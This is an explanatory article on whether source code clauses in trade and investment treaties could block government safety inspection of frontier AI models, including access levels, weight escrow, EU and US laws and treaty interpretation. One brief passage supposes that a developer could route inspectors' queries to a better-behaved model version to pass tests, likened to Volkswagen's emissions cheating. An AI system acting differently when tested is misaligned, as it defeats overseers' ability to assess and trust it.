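# Could trade and investment treaties block mandatory safety inspection of frontier AI?

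## What would AI safety inspection require, and how can a treaty reach it?

A government that requires safety inspections of advanced AI may face tariffs on its exports or have to pay damages if it loses a case over the law under a trade or investment treaty. The inspection law, like other national laws, would normally remain in force, but the possible expense can deter a government from passing it.

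The laws in question concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. A model consists of ordinary software and model weights, the numbers it learns in training, which together determine what it does. Nobody can tell just by reading the weights whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, so officials have to test it. Unless a law says otherwise, they can test only as much as the company allows. An inspection mandate is a law that obliges an AI developer or computing provider to give a public authority, or an auditor the authority appoints, access to a model, its weights or information about them.

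Governments signed trade and investment treaties to reassure companies that sell or invest abroad, which worried that foreign governments would demand their technology as a condition of doing business. Many recent trade agreements therefore contain a source code clause, in which each government promises not to require "the transfer of, or access to, source code" of software that the other side's companies own. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, trace the clause to that worry and see a growing tension between the clause and the disclosure that AI regulators will need.

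### What an inspector would receive

Model access is the mandate closest to what people usually mean by inspection. The shallower form is black-box access, in which the inspector sends questions to the model and studies the answers. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the inspector connects through an application programming interface (API, the channel that customers' software also uses), so the developer gives up little that a paying customer could not get. White-box access is deeper and adds the weights and the model's internal activity while it works. The inspector can then retrain the model slightly, for example to remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests, and measure abilities that the refusals had hidden. This work can be done on the developer's own machines, so the weights need not leave the building.

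These terms come from Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which argued that the depth of access limits what an audit can find. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer trained the model, on what data, where it runs, and what the company's own tests found. With this kind of access, copies of documents do leave the company, and an inspector may also want to question staff. According to Jones and colleagues, developers resist deep access because they fear exposing trade secrets and receiving a bad assessment. Treaties protect trade secrets but do not protect a company from an unflattering test result.

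A government will struggle to justify inspecting a model from the inside if it could learn the same thing from outside, so the depth of access an inspector needs matters legally. The evidence favours deeper access but does not establish how deep it must be. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two predictive models, one for reoffending and one for healthcare coverage, and varied the data that the auditor received. Common ways of thinning out or anonymising individual records could sharply raise the auditor's error rate, even though checking whether a model treats different groups alike is among the simplest tasks in the field. But the experiment tested access to records about people, not to a frontier model's weights. The case for access to weights rests mainly on reasoning about which tests it would make possible, and Jones and colleagues concede that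 nobody can yet say how much disclosure an effective audit of a large model will require.

Weight escrow goes further than access because the developer deposits a copy of the weights with a government or a trusted third party. The holder may open it only under stated conditions, such as after a serious accident or on a court's order. Business software has long had a similar arrangement, in which a supplier leaves source code with an agent who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. Leaked model weights would be far worse than leaked source code. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who copies that drive has the result of an enormously expensive training run, can remove the model's safeguards, and cannot meaningfully be made to give it back. Escrow also gives foreign intelligence services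 another target, so the risk of theft is a safety objection as much as a commercial one.

Under compute reporting, the inspector receives figures without examining a model. A developer tells the authorities about a large training run, or a data centre operator reports its computing clusters and perhaps the customers who rent them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that this approach is appealing because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because computation is a physical resource that a regulator can detect and count. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the proposals for international agreements that the paper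 reviews have thresholds as low as 10^21. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, since better algorithms need less computation to reach the same capability.

The executive order also applied to clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, so a regulator who is told only about finished runs may find out too late. Developers fear that reporting would show rivals the size and timing of their next model, while cloud companies fear that it would expose their customer lists.

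### Where the law stands in December 2026

White-box inspection is already law in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 empowers the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models. Under *Article 92*, the Commission may request access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". It can do so when the documents it has are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

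Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, access may include model weights, which Article 92 does not mention, as well as source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the integrity of a test but removes a record that could help the developer discover a leak.

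The same regulation contains safeguards that would matter in a treaty case. Outside experts must be independent of the developer, maintain security protocols and preserve confidentiality, and the developer may object to an expert who lacks independence. Developers have no duty to deposit a copy of the weights. But the Commission sets the technical means and conditions of access in each decision, so how close an evaluation comes to a transfer of weights will vary by case.

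National authorities in the EU hold a separate and narrower power, which matters less to frontier developers than Article 92. The European Commission's *Article 74* concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. An authority may see the source code of such a system only if it needs the code to assess conformity with the Act's technical requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. Legislators narrowed this power during drafting. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the technical requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports, so until then an authority has little conformity to assess.

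The AI Act also contains a compute reporting duty. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks.

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). None of these duties involves an official inspecting a model. Illinois comes closer to inspection. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July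 2026).

Three bills before Congress would go well past this, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as the toughest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government evaluators.

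Their prospects are uncertain. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking comments on its text when they released their outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

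Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so it is not an inspection mandate and gives a foreign complainant little to challenge. Weight escrow is the furthest from enactment because none of the laws in force described here requires it.

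### Two routes of challenge

Another government or a foreign investor could challenge one of these laws, and the two kinds of challenge lead to quite different results.

Suppose Britain passed a weight escrow law and a Japanese developer objected. Both countries belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024. The developer could not bring a case under the agreement's trade rules. It would have to persuade the Japanese government to bring one, and the government would weigh the complaint against everything else it wants from Britain. If Japan went ahead, the two governments would first hold consultations, and then a panel of three would hear the dispute. The panel could not repeal the escrow law, but if it found a breach, Britain would be expected to remove it within a reasonable time. If Britain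 did not, Japan could suspend trade benefits of equivalent value, typically by raising tariffs.

Governments sometimes keep a law that breaks trade rules and accept retaliation. In 1998 the European Union lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, but it kept the ban. The following year arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate to the value of $116.8 million a year, and it put 100 per cent duties on a list of European foods. This kind of retaliation presses the losing government to change its law. It does not compensate for sales already lost, and none of the money goes to the company that complained.

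The amount of retaliation allowed depends on how much trade was lost because of the breach. If a developer let the inspectors in and kept selling, it would have lost few sales, so its government might win the case but gain the right to only slight retaliation. The loss would be larger if the developer had withdrawn its model from the market.

A government that loses a case before a WTO panel can now keep the panel's report from becoming binding by appealing it. Appeals go to the standing Appellate Body, which has had no members since November 2020 because the United States has blocked appointments for years. The EU, China, Japan, Britain and several others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them. The lack of a working appeals body protects inspection laws less than it seems to, because source code clauses are in regional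 and bilateral agreements, most of which have no appeal stage to block. The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs) that the United States has concluded since 2025 have no panels and rely on consultation and tariffs.

The other route is investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). If an investment treaty between a company's home state and the host state allows it, the company can file a claim itself, without needing its government to act. A tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, then decides whether the host state has broken the treaty's promises to investors. The normal remedy is compensation, which can cover losses the investor has already suffered, while the law that caused them stays in force. Awards are also hard to escape, because more than 150 states belong to the convention behind the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, and each has agreed to enforce the sums its tribunals award as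 if its own courts had ordered them. An investment claim therefore exposes the host state to a liability of uncertain size, whereas a trade dispute threatens exporters who may have nothing to do with AI.

### How tribunals read a treaty, and whom it protects

On either route, the outcome depends on what the treaty's words mean. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires adjudicators to read the words in good faith and give them their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble and any annexes. Adjudicators also consider later agreements between the parties about what a term means, and consistent later practice that shows their agreement. Under Article 32, they use the negotiating records mainly to check their reading, or to settle the meaning when the text remains ambiguous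 or leads to an absurd result. The United States never ratified the convention, but it accepts most of these rules as customary law, and WTO panels apply them on the same basis.

Under this method, a treaty term can cover more than the technology of the year it was signed. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's 2001 promise to open up the distribution of sound recordings extended to music delivered over the internet, because the meaning of such a general term can change over time. Source code clauses mostly date from before governments thought of inspecting model weights, so a tribunal would face a similar choice about whether those clauses cover weights.

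In most places, a developer cannot defeat an inspection law by invoking a trade treaty in an ordinary court. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Portugal v Council* (1999) that it would not generally review EU laws against WTO rules, partly because Europe's main trading partners did not let their own courts do so, and European negotiators would lose room for manoeuvre if EU courts did. Many newer EU trade agreements explicitly rule out direct reliance on them in court. In the United States, the statute that put the WTO agreements into effect bars private parties from suing under them and allows only the federal government to ask a court to set aside a state law for breaching them. A foreign developer therefore could not use WTO rules to overturn the Illinois audit duty in an American court, although the federal government would have to answer for that duty at the WTO.

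All these treaties protect foreigners. A source code clause covers software that a person of the other party owns, and an investment treaty covers investors of the other party. When Illinois orders an audit of OpenAI, an American company, no source code clause protects OpenAI. A French or Chinese developer that sells in Illinois is a foreign person there, however, and a foreign shareholder in an American developer may count as an investor under some treaties. The United States and China can still, for the most part, inspect their own developers without breaching a treaty. But the frontier models available in most other countries come largely from American and Chinese companies, so an inspector in Brussels, London or Tokyo will usually be inspecting a foreign company.

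## Which governments have promised not to demand source code?

Canada has promised the United States not to demand source code from American companies such as OpenAI. The European Union has made no such promise.

### How the promise spread

The complaints behind the clause were mainly about China, where foreign companies said officials demanded their technology, sometimes through written rules and sometimes through hints. In late 2014, China's banking regulator told companies that sold computer equipment to banks to turn over source code and submit to audits. Beijing called this a security measure, American business groups called it protectionism, and China suspended the rules in April 2015. Companies' worries at the time therefore included demands for code in the name of security, which makes it harder to argue today that the clause has nothing to do with safety inspection.

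Japan and Mongolia put an early version of this promise into a trade agreement they signed in February 2015. The United States and eleven other countries then included it in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States abandoned in January 2017. The remaining eleven kept the clause in the CPTPP, which they signed in 2018. Its Article 14.17 forbids a member to require source code "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of software owned by a person of another member, but it covers only mass-market software. Britain's accession has taken effect one country at a time. It began to apply between Britain and Mexico only on 22 June 2026, according to ABC Color's *Tras ratificación de México, Reino Unido se adhiere al Tratado Transpacífico* (2026).

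After leaving the Pacific agreement, the United States wrote a broader clause into its next two deals, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) and a digital trade agreement with Japan, which both took effect in 2020. The clause protects algorithms expressed in source code as well as the code itself, and it is no longer limited to mass-market software. But it allows a regulator to demand code for a specific investigation or inspection.

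The EU made the promise to Japan in an agreement that took effect in 2019, and to Britain in their post-Brexit trade agreement. Britain repeated it in digital agreements with Singapore (2022) and Ukraine (2024). The newest European example is the EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, which has applied since 1 February 2026 and protects companies against forced disclosure of source code (Geist 2026, *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*).

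Many governments never agreed to the clause. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which joins China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the countries of South-East Asia, only lists source code as a subject for future dialogue. WTO negotiators also left the clause out of the electronic commerce agreement whose text they settled in July 2024. China, whose conduct prompted the clause, has not made the promise to the United States.

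### Second thoughts in Wellington and Washington

New Zealand was the first government to pull back from negotiating new source code clauses, though the CPTPP's clause still binds it. It did so after a November 2021 report by the Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that hears claims that the Crown has breached its 1840 treaty with the Māori. The Tribunal found that the CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter put Māori interests in data and knowledge at significant risk, and that the agreement's exceptions did not protect those interests well enough.

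The American reversal mattered more, because the United States had been the clause's main sponsor. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a source code rule in the WTO talks and for proposals on the free flow of data. The trade representative's office said Congress and regulators still needed room to decide how to govern these matters. The decision changed only what the United States asked for in new negotiations, so its existing clauses with Canada, Mexico and Japan remained in force.

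The withdrawal also split the president's own party. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky were among the Democrats who welcomed it, arguing that trade rules should not restrict Congress before it had legislated on AI and large technology companies. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who then chaired the committee responsible for trade, called the withdrawal a win for China.

Two groups outside Congress have been prominent among the opponents. Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, argues that the clauses give companies a right to secrecy that can stop officials from looking for bias or danger in software before it does harm. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, has made a similar case in Brussels, where it worries that the EU will promise in a trade agreement not to demand source code that it may later need to inspect under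 its own AI law. Both groups give little weight to theft, because neither speaks for companies that would lose if their code leaked.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes money from technology companies, defends these promises as protection against theft. It argues that source code is easy to copy and that a government that demands it can pass it to a local competitor. Other defenders, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy institute with corporate and government funders, have put more stress on geopolitics, arguing that China will write the rules for digital trade if the United States stops doing so. Among the defenders, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) speaks most directly for the companies, since its members include Google and Meta, which develop advanced models.

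CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) stresses that regulators can still obtain code for a particular investigation, which answers much of what Public Citizen fears. But it also praises the clauses for stopping regulators from using licensing or certification to compel disclosure, and says they keep core assets from being "exposed to regulators or competitors". A law that makes developers submit their models for testing before release is a kind of certification, so by the industry's own account the clauses are meant to limit some regulators as well as prevent theft.

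Both camps are arguing mostly from the wording, because no panel is known to have ruled on a source code clause.

### The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

The second Trump administration revived the clause in its first two ARTs, with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts observed in *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground* that the two texts had features of binding international agreements, unlike the administration's earlier framework deals. By March 2026 the United States had signed eight ARTs, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026). In August CCIA counted ten concluded ARTs, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan.

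All ten agreements contain nearly the same promise, that the partner will not make American companies transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. That list is much longer than the one in the CPTPP or USMCA. Only the partner makes the promise, so Indonesia owes it to OpenAI but the United States owes nothing similar to an Indonesian developer. In Taiwan's agreement, the United States merely affirms that it has no such measures in place. Like USMCA, all ten let a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection if the regulator guards against leaks.

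A concluded ART takes effect only after both governments have told each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures. The wait after that ranges from zero days for Cambodia to 90 days for Indonesia.

Ecuador's agreement is not in force. Its Constitutional Court ruled in October 2026 that the National Assembly must approve the agreement before ratification, and the court must still review whether the agreement's content is constitutional (Ecuadorinmediato, *Corte Constitucional determina que acuerdo comercial con Estados Unidos requiere aprobación*, 2026).

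It is less clear whether Malaysia is bound. Its trade ministry said in February 2026 that the agreement would take effect only once the two sides had exchanged notices (Malay Mail, 2026). Later that month the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to negotiate. Malaysia's trade minister then declared the agreement no longer in force, according to a second-hand account in WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*. The reported declaration is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement, which implied that the agreement had not yet taken effect, and CCIA still listed it among the concluded ARTs in August. This evidence does not establish that Malaysia is bound.

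Guatemala is carrying out its side of the agreement. Canal Antigua's *Guatemala por completar 101 compromisos en acuerdo arancelario con EE. UU* (2026) reported that the economy minister said in September that the government had completed 44 of 145 planned actions. Prensa Libre's *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU* (2026) reported that business groups were still waiting in late October for changes to some 20 laws. But a government can start on its promises before they bind it, so these figures do not show that the agreement is in force. It is also unclear whether the other seven partners have finished exchanging notices. Until they have, general treaty law requires only that a country that has signed an agreement subject to ratification do nothing to defeat its purpose.

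An eleventh agreement, with Thailand, may follow. On 17 November, the American and Thai leaders announced progress on an ART in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026). The two sides had substantially concluded their talks but gave no signing date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and Thailand Say Reciprocal Trade Talks Are Substantially Complete* (2026). The joint statement does not create a source code clause.

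### Enforcement without a panel

Suppose Indonesia's ART were in force and Indonesia required OpenAI to open its model to inspectors before selling it there. If the United States thought this broke the agreement, it would consult Indonesia "when practicable" and could then act under US law, which in practice means tariffs. WTO rules would limit those tariffs to the value of the trade that OpenAI lost, but the agreement sets no such limit. Indonesia could argue that its law fell within the allowance for inspections, but there would be no panel to hear the argument, so it would have to persuade the United States.

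Most of the ARTs, including Indonesia's, also say that nothing in them prevents additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect national security. A partner could therefore keep every promise in the text and still face a tariff over its AI law. Bangladesh accepted the harshest terms. If consultations fail, the United States may restore the "reciprocal" tariff rate that President Trump set for Bangladesh in April 2025.

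That threat is weaker than it was when Bangladesh signed. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them, and Bangladesh's consent cannot give the president a power that Congress has not granted. CFR's *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* explains that the administration then turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Section 301 of the same act is better suited to a dispute over source code, because it permits tariffs against unfair foreign practices with no fixed ceiling, though the trade representative must investigate first. The United States can therefore still punish an ART partner, but more slowly than in 2025.

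### North America and the EU-Canada agreement

The most important clause for American developers is the one in USMCA, and its future is less certain than it was. On 1 July 2026, at the joint review the agreement requires after six years, the United States declined to extend it for another 16 years, though Canada and Mexico both wanted to. According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), the agreement remains fully in force until 1 July 2036. Canada's and Mexico's obligations to American developers are therefore unchanged for now. The three governments must now review the agreement every year, and they can still extend it at any time if their leaders confirm this in writing. Any of them may also withdraw on six months' notice.

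On 30 October 2026 the EU and Canada concluded talks on a digital trade agreement. It still needs legal checking and translation before it can go to the Council and the European Parliament, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026). The text is not public, and Geist, a Canadian law professor, expects it to stay that way for months. He predicts that it will follow the EU's agreement with Singapore. The official summary, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026), does not mention source code. It lists areas in which Canada keeps its ability to regulate, including cybersecurity and national security but not AI.

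### Who has promised what to whom

The table shows the position in December 2026 for the pairs of governments most likely to matter, with a few others for contrast. "Yes" means a source code clause is in force between the two governments, though the clause would not necessarily forbid a particular inspection.

| Inspecting government | Developer | Clause in force? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | OpenAI (US) | Yes | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
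| United States | A Canadian developer | Yes | The same article, which is reciprocal |
| Japan | Anthropic (US) | Yes | US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, Article 17 |
| EU | A UK-owned developer | Yes | EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Article 207 |
| EU | A Japanese developer | Yes | EU-Japan Economic Partnership Agreement, Article 8.73 |
| UK | A Japanese developer | Yes | CPTPP, Article 14.17, and the UK-Japan agreement |
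| EU | A US developer | No | A joint statement and a tariff deal only |
| UK | A US developer | No | The 2025 Economic Prosperity Deal is not legally binding |
| EU | A Canadian developer | No | Negotiations concluded, text unpublished |
| Ecuador | A US developer | No | ART signed, awaiting the National Assembly |
| United States | DeepSeek (China) | No | No such clause between the two |
| China | A US developer | No | No such clause between the two |

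The EU has a trade deal with the United States, but the source code promises that CCIA quotes all come from the ten ARTs, not from the EU deal. EU member states gave the deal their final approval on 25 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). It sets American tariffs on most European exports at 15 per cent and removes European tariffs on American industrial goods. The joint statement behind it also covers digital trade, but CCIA classes that statement, like the American deals with Britain, India and South Korea, as a framework for later binding agreements.

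The EU has the strongest inspection power in force, but it has made no source code promise that covers American developers. Canada and Japan have made one, but Japan's 2025 AI law relies largely on voluntary cooperation, and Canada's last attempt at a general AI law lapsed in January 2025. A dispute over a source code clause would be more likely if either country adopted an inspection power like the EU's Article 92. Canada would be more exposed than Japan, because USMCA has dispute panels and the US-Japan digital agreement does not.

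A developer's nationality can also be less obvious than the table suggests. A company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, though sometimes only if it does real business there. The London subsidiary of an American group might therefore use the EU's agreement with Britain to resist an EU demand for source code, if the subsidiary rather than its parent owns the code. A Chinese group could try the same in Canada through an American subsidiary.

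## Do source code clauses cover model weights and test access?

Most source code clauses probably do not cover model weights, and they do not stop an inspector from sending questions to a model. They do cover much of the program code around the weights, and inspectors often need that code too. No panel has ruled on either point, so these readings rest on the wording of the clauses.

An inspector might ask a developer for five things: training code, inference code, the model's weights, an interface for sending queries, and documents about how the developer built and tested the model. Training code feeds data through the model and adjusts its weights. Inference code loads the finished weights and runs the model whenever somebody sends it a query.

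| Agreement | What a government may not demand | When the ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure | Access is a condition for import, distribution, sale or use |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Access is a condition for import, distribution, sale or use |
| EU-UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code | Whether or not access is a condition of anything |
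| UK-Ukraine agreement, Article 132-P | Source code, including an algorithm embedded in it | Whether or not access is a condition of anything |
| US-Malaysia ART, Article 3.4 | A particular technology, production process, source code or other proprietary knowledge | Access is a condition for doing business |

All five articles have exceptions, including some for regulators, but a government needs an exception only if the ban covers what it asked for.

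### Program code and documents

None of the agreements examined in *Algorithms Off-limits* (Irion, 2022) defines source code. Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, therefore looks for the term's ordinary meaning, as the Vienna Convention requires, and starts from the Oxford English Dictionary's "a program in a source language". A source language is one that programmers write in, such as Python, and a computer has to translate it into machine-readable object code before running it. Training code and inference code both fit this definition, even if an AI wrote them, since Irion sees nothing in the ordinary meaning that excludes machine-generated code.

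Written safety documents are not source code, and a footnote agreed between Britain and Ukraine makes this almost certain. The footnote, reproduced in the UK Government's *UK Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement* (2023), extends the source code clause to an algorithm embedded in the code but not to the same algorithm in any other form, "including in prose".

USMCA has no such footnote. Its digital trade chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). A developer could argue that a document describing its training method step by step discloses the algorithm, whatever language the document is in. The argument is weaker for test results and safety plans, which do not describe how the code works.

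The CPTPP protects less code than the other agreements because its article covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The article does not define mass-market software, but the term ordinarily means software that a company sells in the same form to anyone who wants it. That description fits a chatbot with millions of subscribers but not a model that its developer offers only to a few vetted customers. The exclusion for critical infrastructure is harder to apply, because the same general-purpose model can help with homework and with running a power grid. Read literally, the exclusion would remove all protection from such a model, but a panel might prefer to exclude only the version that the grid operator uses.

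### Are weights source code?

The case for treating weights as source code is that they are what a competitor would most like to steal. The same inference code can run many models of the same design, and the weights make some more capable than others. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) describes the source code clause as a safeguard for intellectual property against forced disclosure. If that is its purpose, it would be odd for the clause to protect the inference code but not the weights.

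Jones and colleagues learned from computer scientists that their field has no settled definition of source code. They note that people often call machine learning models "code" because a computer can execute them, and conclude that a source code clause might reasonably cover algorithms, training data and datasets. Irion is one of the paper's eight authors, so the paper is not an independent second opinion.

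Reading "source code" to include model weights stretches the term too far. Training produces weights through an enormous number of small numerical adjustments. No person or AI writes them in a programming language, and the file contains only numbers. Jones and colleagues themselves describe source code as instructions that a programmer supplies to a computer, and they put weights and code under separate headings when listing what auditors may need.

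Other people who work with AI also distinguish model weights from source code. *Unbundling AI Openness* calls DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, an "open-weight" model. It notes that openness in ordinary software usually means access to source code, whereas AI systems have several components. The EU's 2026 rules on evaluating models also list weights and source code separately.

If weights are code at all, they are closer to object code, the form source code is translated into so a machine can run it. According to an essay in the American legal publication Lawfare, people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". The essay is about free speech, but the technical difference is the same. Trade negotiators knew about that difference long ago. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property protects computer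 programs "whether in source or object code", as Irion points out, while the newer clauses mention only source code.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's purpose helps to interpret the words it contains but does not supply missing ones. A source code clause therefore does not cover weights just because negotiators might have protected them if they had thought of them. A developer has a good argument that they might have, because weights differ from object code. Anyone who bought a program on a disc received its object code, so negotiators had little reason to protect it, but the weights of a leading closed model never reach its customers. The 2009 ruling on China's music market also gives the developer little help, because music sent over the internet is still a sound recording, whereas weights are not a newer format of source code.

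Another clue is in the agreement between Britain and Ukraine, where the article on encryption, just before the one on source code, protects a "private key or other secret parameter". Engineers also call a model's weights its parameters. The encryption article does not protect weights, but it shows that negotiators could protect secret numbers by name when they wanted to.

Under USMCA, a developer might have a stronger case with the word "algorithm", because a running model carries out a defined sequence of steps and the result depends on the weights. But the algorithm has to be one that the source code expresses. In an older spam filter, a programmer might write a rule that adds three points to any message containing the word "lottery". The number three is in the code, so the clause covers it. The code of a modern filter contains only an instruction to combine the message with the weights,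 which are stored in a separate file. This distinction doesn't always hold, since engineers who fit tiny models into household gadgets sometimes put the weights directly in the code. The developer would have a weaker case under the British-Ukrainian footnote, because weights that express an algorithm do so in a form other than source code.

The reading that excludes model weights is therefore stronger, though the parties to a treaty could agree to cover them. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, which follows the agreement's annual reviews, lists a side letter on "source code and model weights" as one possible change, but this is ICPA's speculation, not a government proposal.

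Even if the clause does not cover weights, a government still has to consider it, because weights are useless without a program to run them. An inspector with white-box access may well see some inference code. Someone who holds weights in escrow may also need that code, since the deposit would be of little use after an accident without it. A law that demands the code along with the weights falls under the ban. To avoid the ban, a government could let the developer run the model and require only a tool that reports the model's internal activity. It could also ask for a written description of the model's design, from which outside engineers could write their own inference code. The footnote in the British-Ukrainian agreement leaves room for such a request, but under USMCA the developer might object that the description reveals an algorithm.

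### Does sending queries count as access to source code?

Irion (2021), in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for the German consumer federation vzbv, argued that the clause is also an obstacle to black-box testing. The argument is that a model's interface is written in source code, which the clause protects, so a government that requires access to the interface breaches the clause. The 2022 paper applied this to the EU's Digital Services Act, then a proposal, which would let approved researchers study large platforms through interfaces. Irion concluded that such access would be inconsistent with the clause. If so, even black-box testing, the shallowest form of inspection, would need an exception.

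The clauses forbid demands for access to source code, which is narrower than access to software. An inspector who tests a model by sending it questions through an interface sees its answers, not its code. If that were access to source code, developers would already have given it to every paying customer.

Jones and colleagues think that even a fairly narrow reading of source code clauses may include interfaces, since part of an interface is code meant for outsiders. But outsiders need only the list of commands the interface accepts, and developers publish that list so that customers can use the interface.

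Irion's argument is much stronger when a regulator demands to read the interface's own code, because the clause forbids exactly that. A regulator might have good reason to read it, since a developer could secretly send inspectors' questions to a better-behaved version of the model. Volkswagen similarly used software to cheat in emissions tests, and Irion recounts how American academics found the offending section by reading the code. A law requiring developers to build a standard interface for auditors would be a less clear case. Irion counts that as a breach too, but the developer would only have to write new code and could keep that code secret.

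### When access is not a condition of sale

The CPTPP and USMCA bans on demanding source code apply only when access is a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, or products containing it. DFAT's *Chapter Summary* (2016), the Australian foreign ministry's explanation of the original Pacific agreement, describes the clause as protecting companies that seek to import or distribute software. A critic's account of USMCA in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) also treats the clause as a ban on conditions of sale, and compares it to a rule that would stop Canada's health department from inspecting how companies make drugs.

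These words may protect training code less than they first appear to. Suppose an American developer trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Canada, and Canada keeps the model off the market until inspectors have read the training code. Nobody imports, sells or uses the training code in Canada, and the code produces the model but isn't part of it. Read literally, then, the clause does not forbid Canada's demand. A panel might well resist that result, since the training code contains some of the developer's most valuable methods, but it would have to justify departing from the wording.

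Inference code is easier to bring within the clause, even when it stays on a server in Texas, because a Canadian customer who sends questions to the model is, in any ordinary sense, using the software in Canada. An earlier Japanese draft for a different agreement would have fitted such cases better because it applied to conditions for "providing services related to such software" (quoted by the Software Freedom Law Center in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software*, 2015).

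A developer that trains its model in Quebec is using its training code in Canada, so if Canada forbade the training run until inspectors had seen that code, it would be making access a condition of use. A ban on using a new model inside the company until inspectors had read its inference code would do the same, because the clause does not limit "use" to use by customers.

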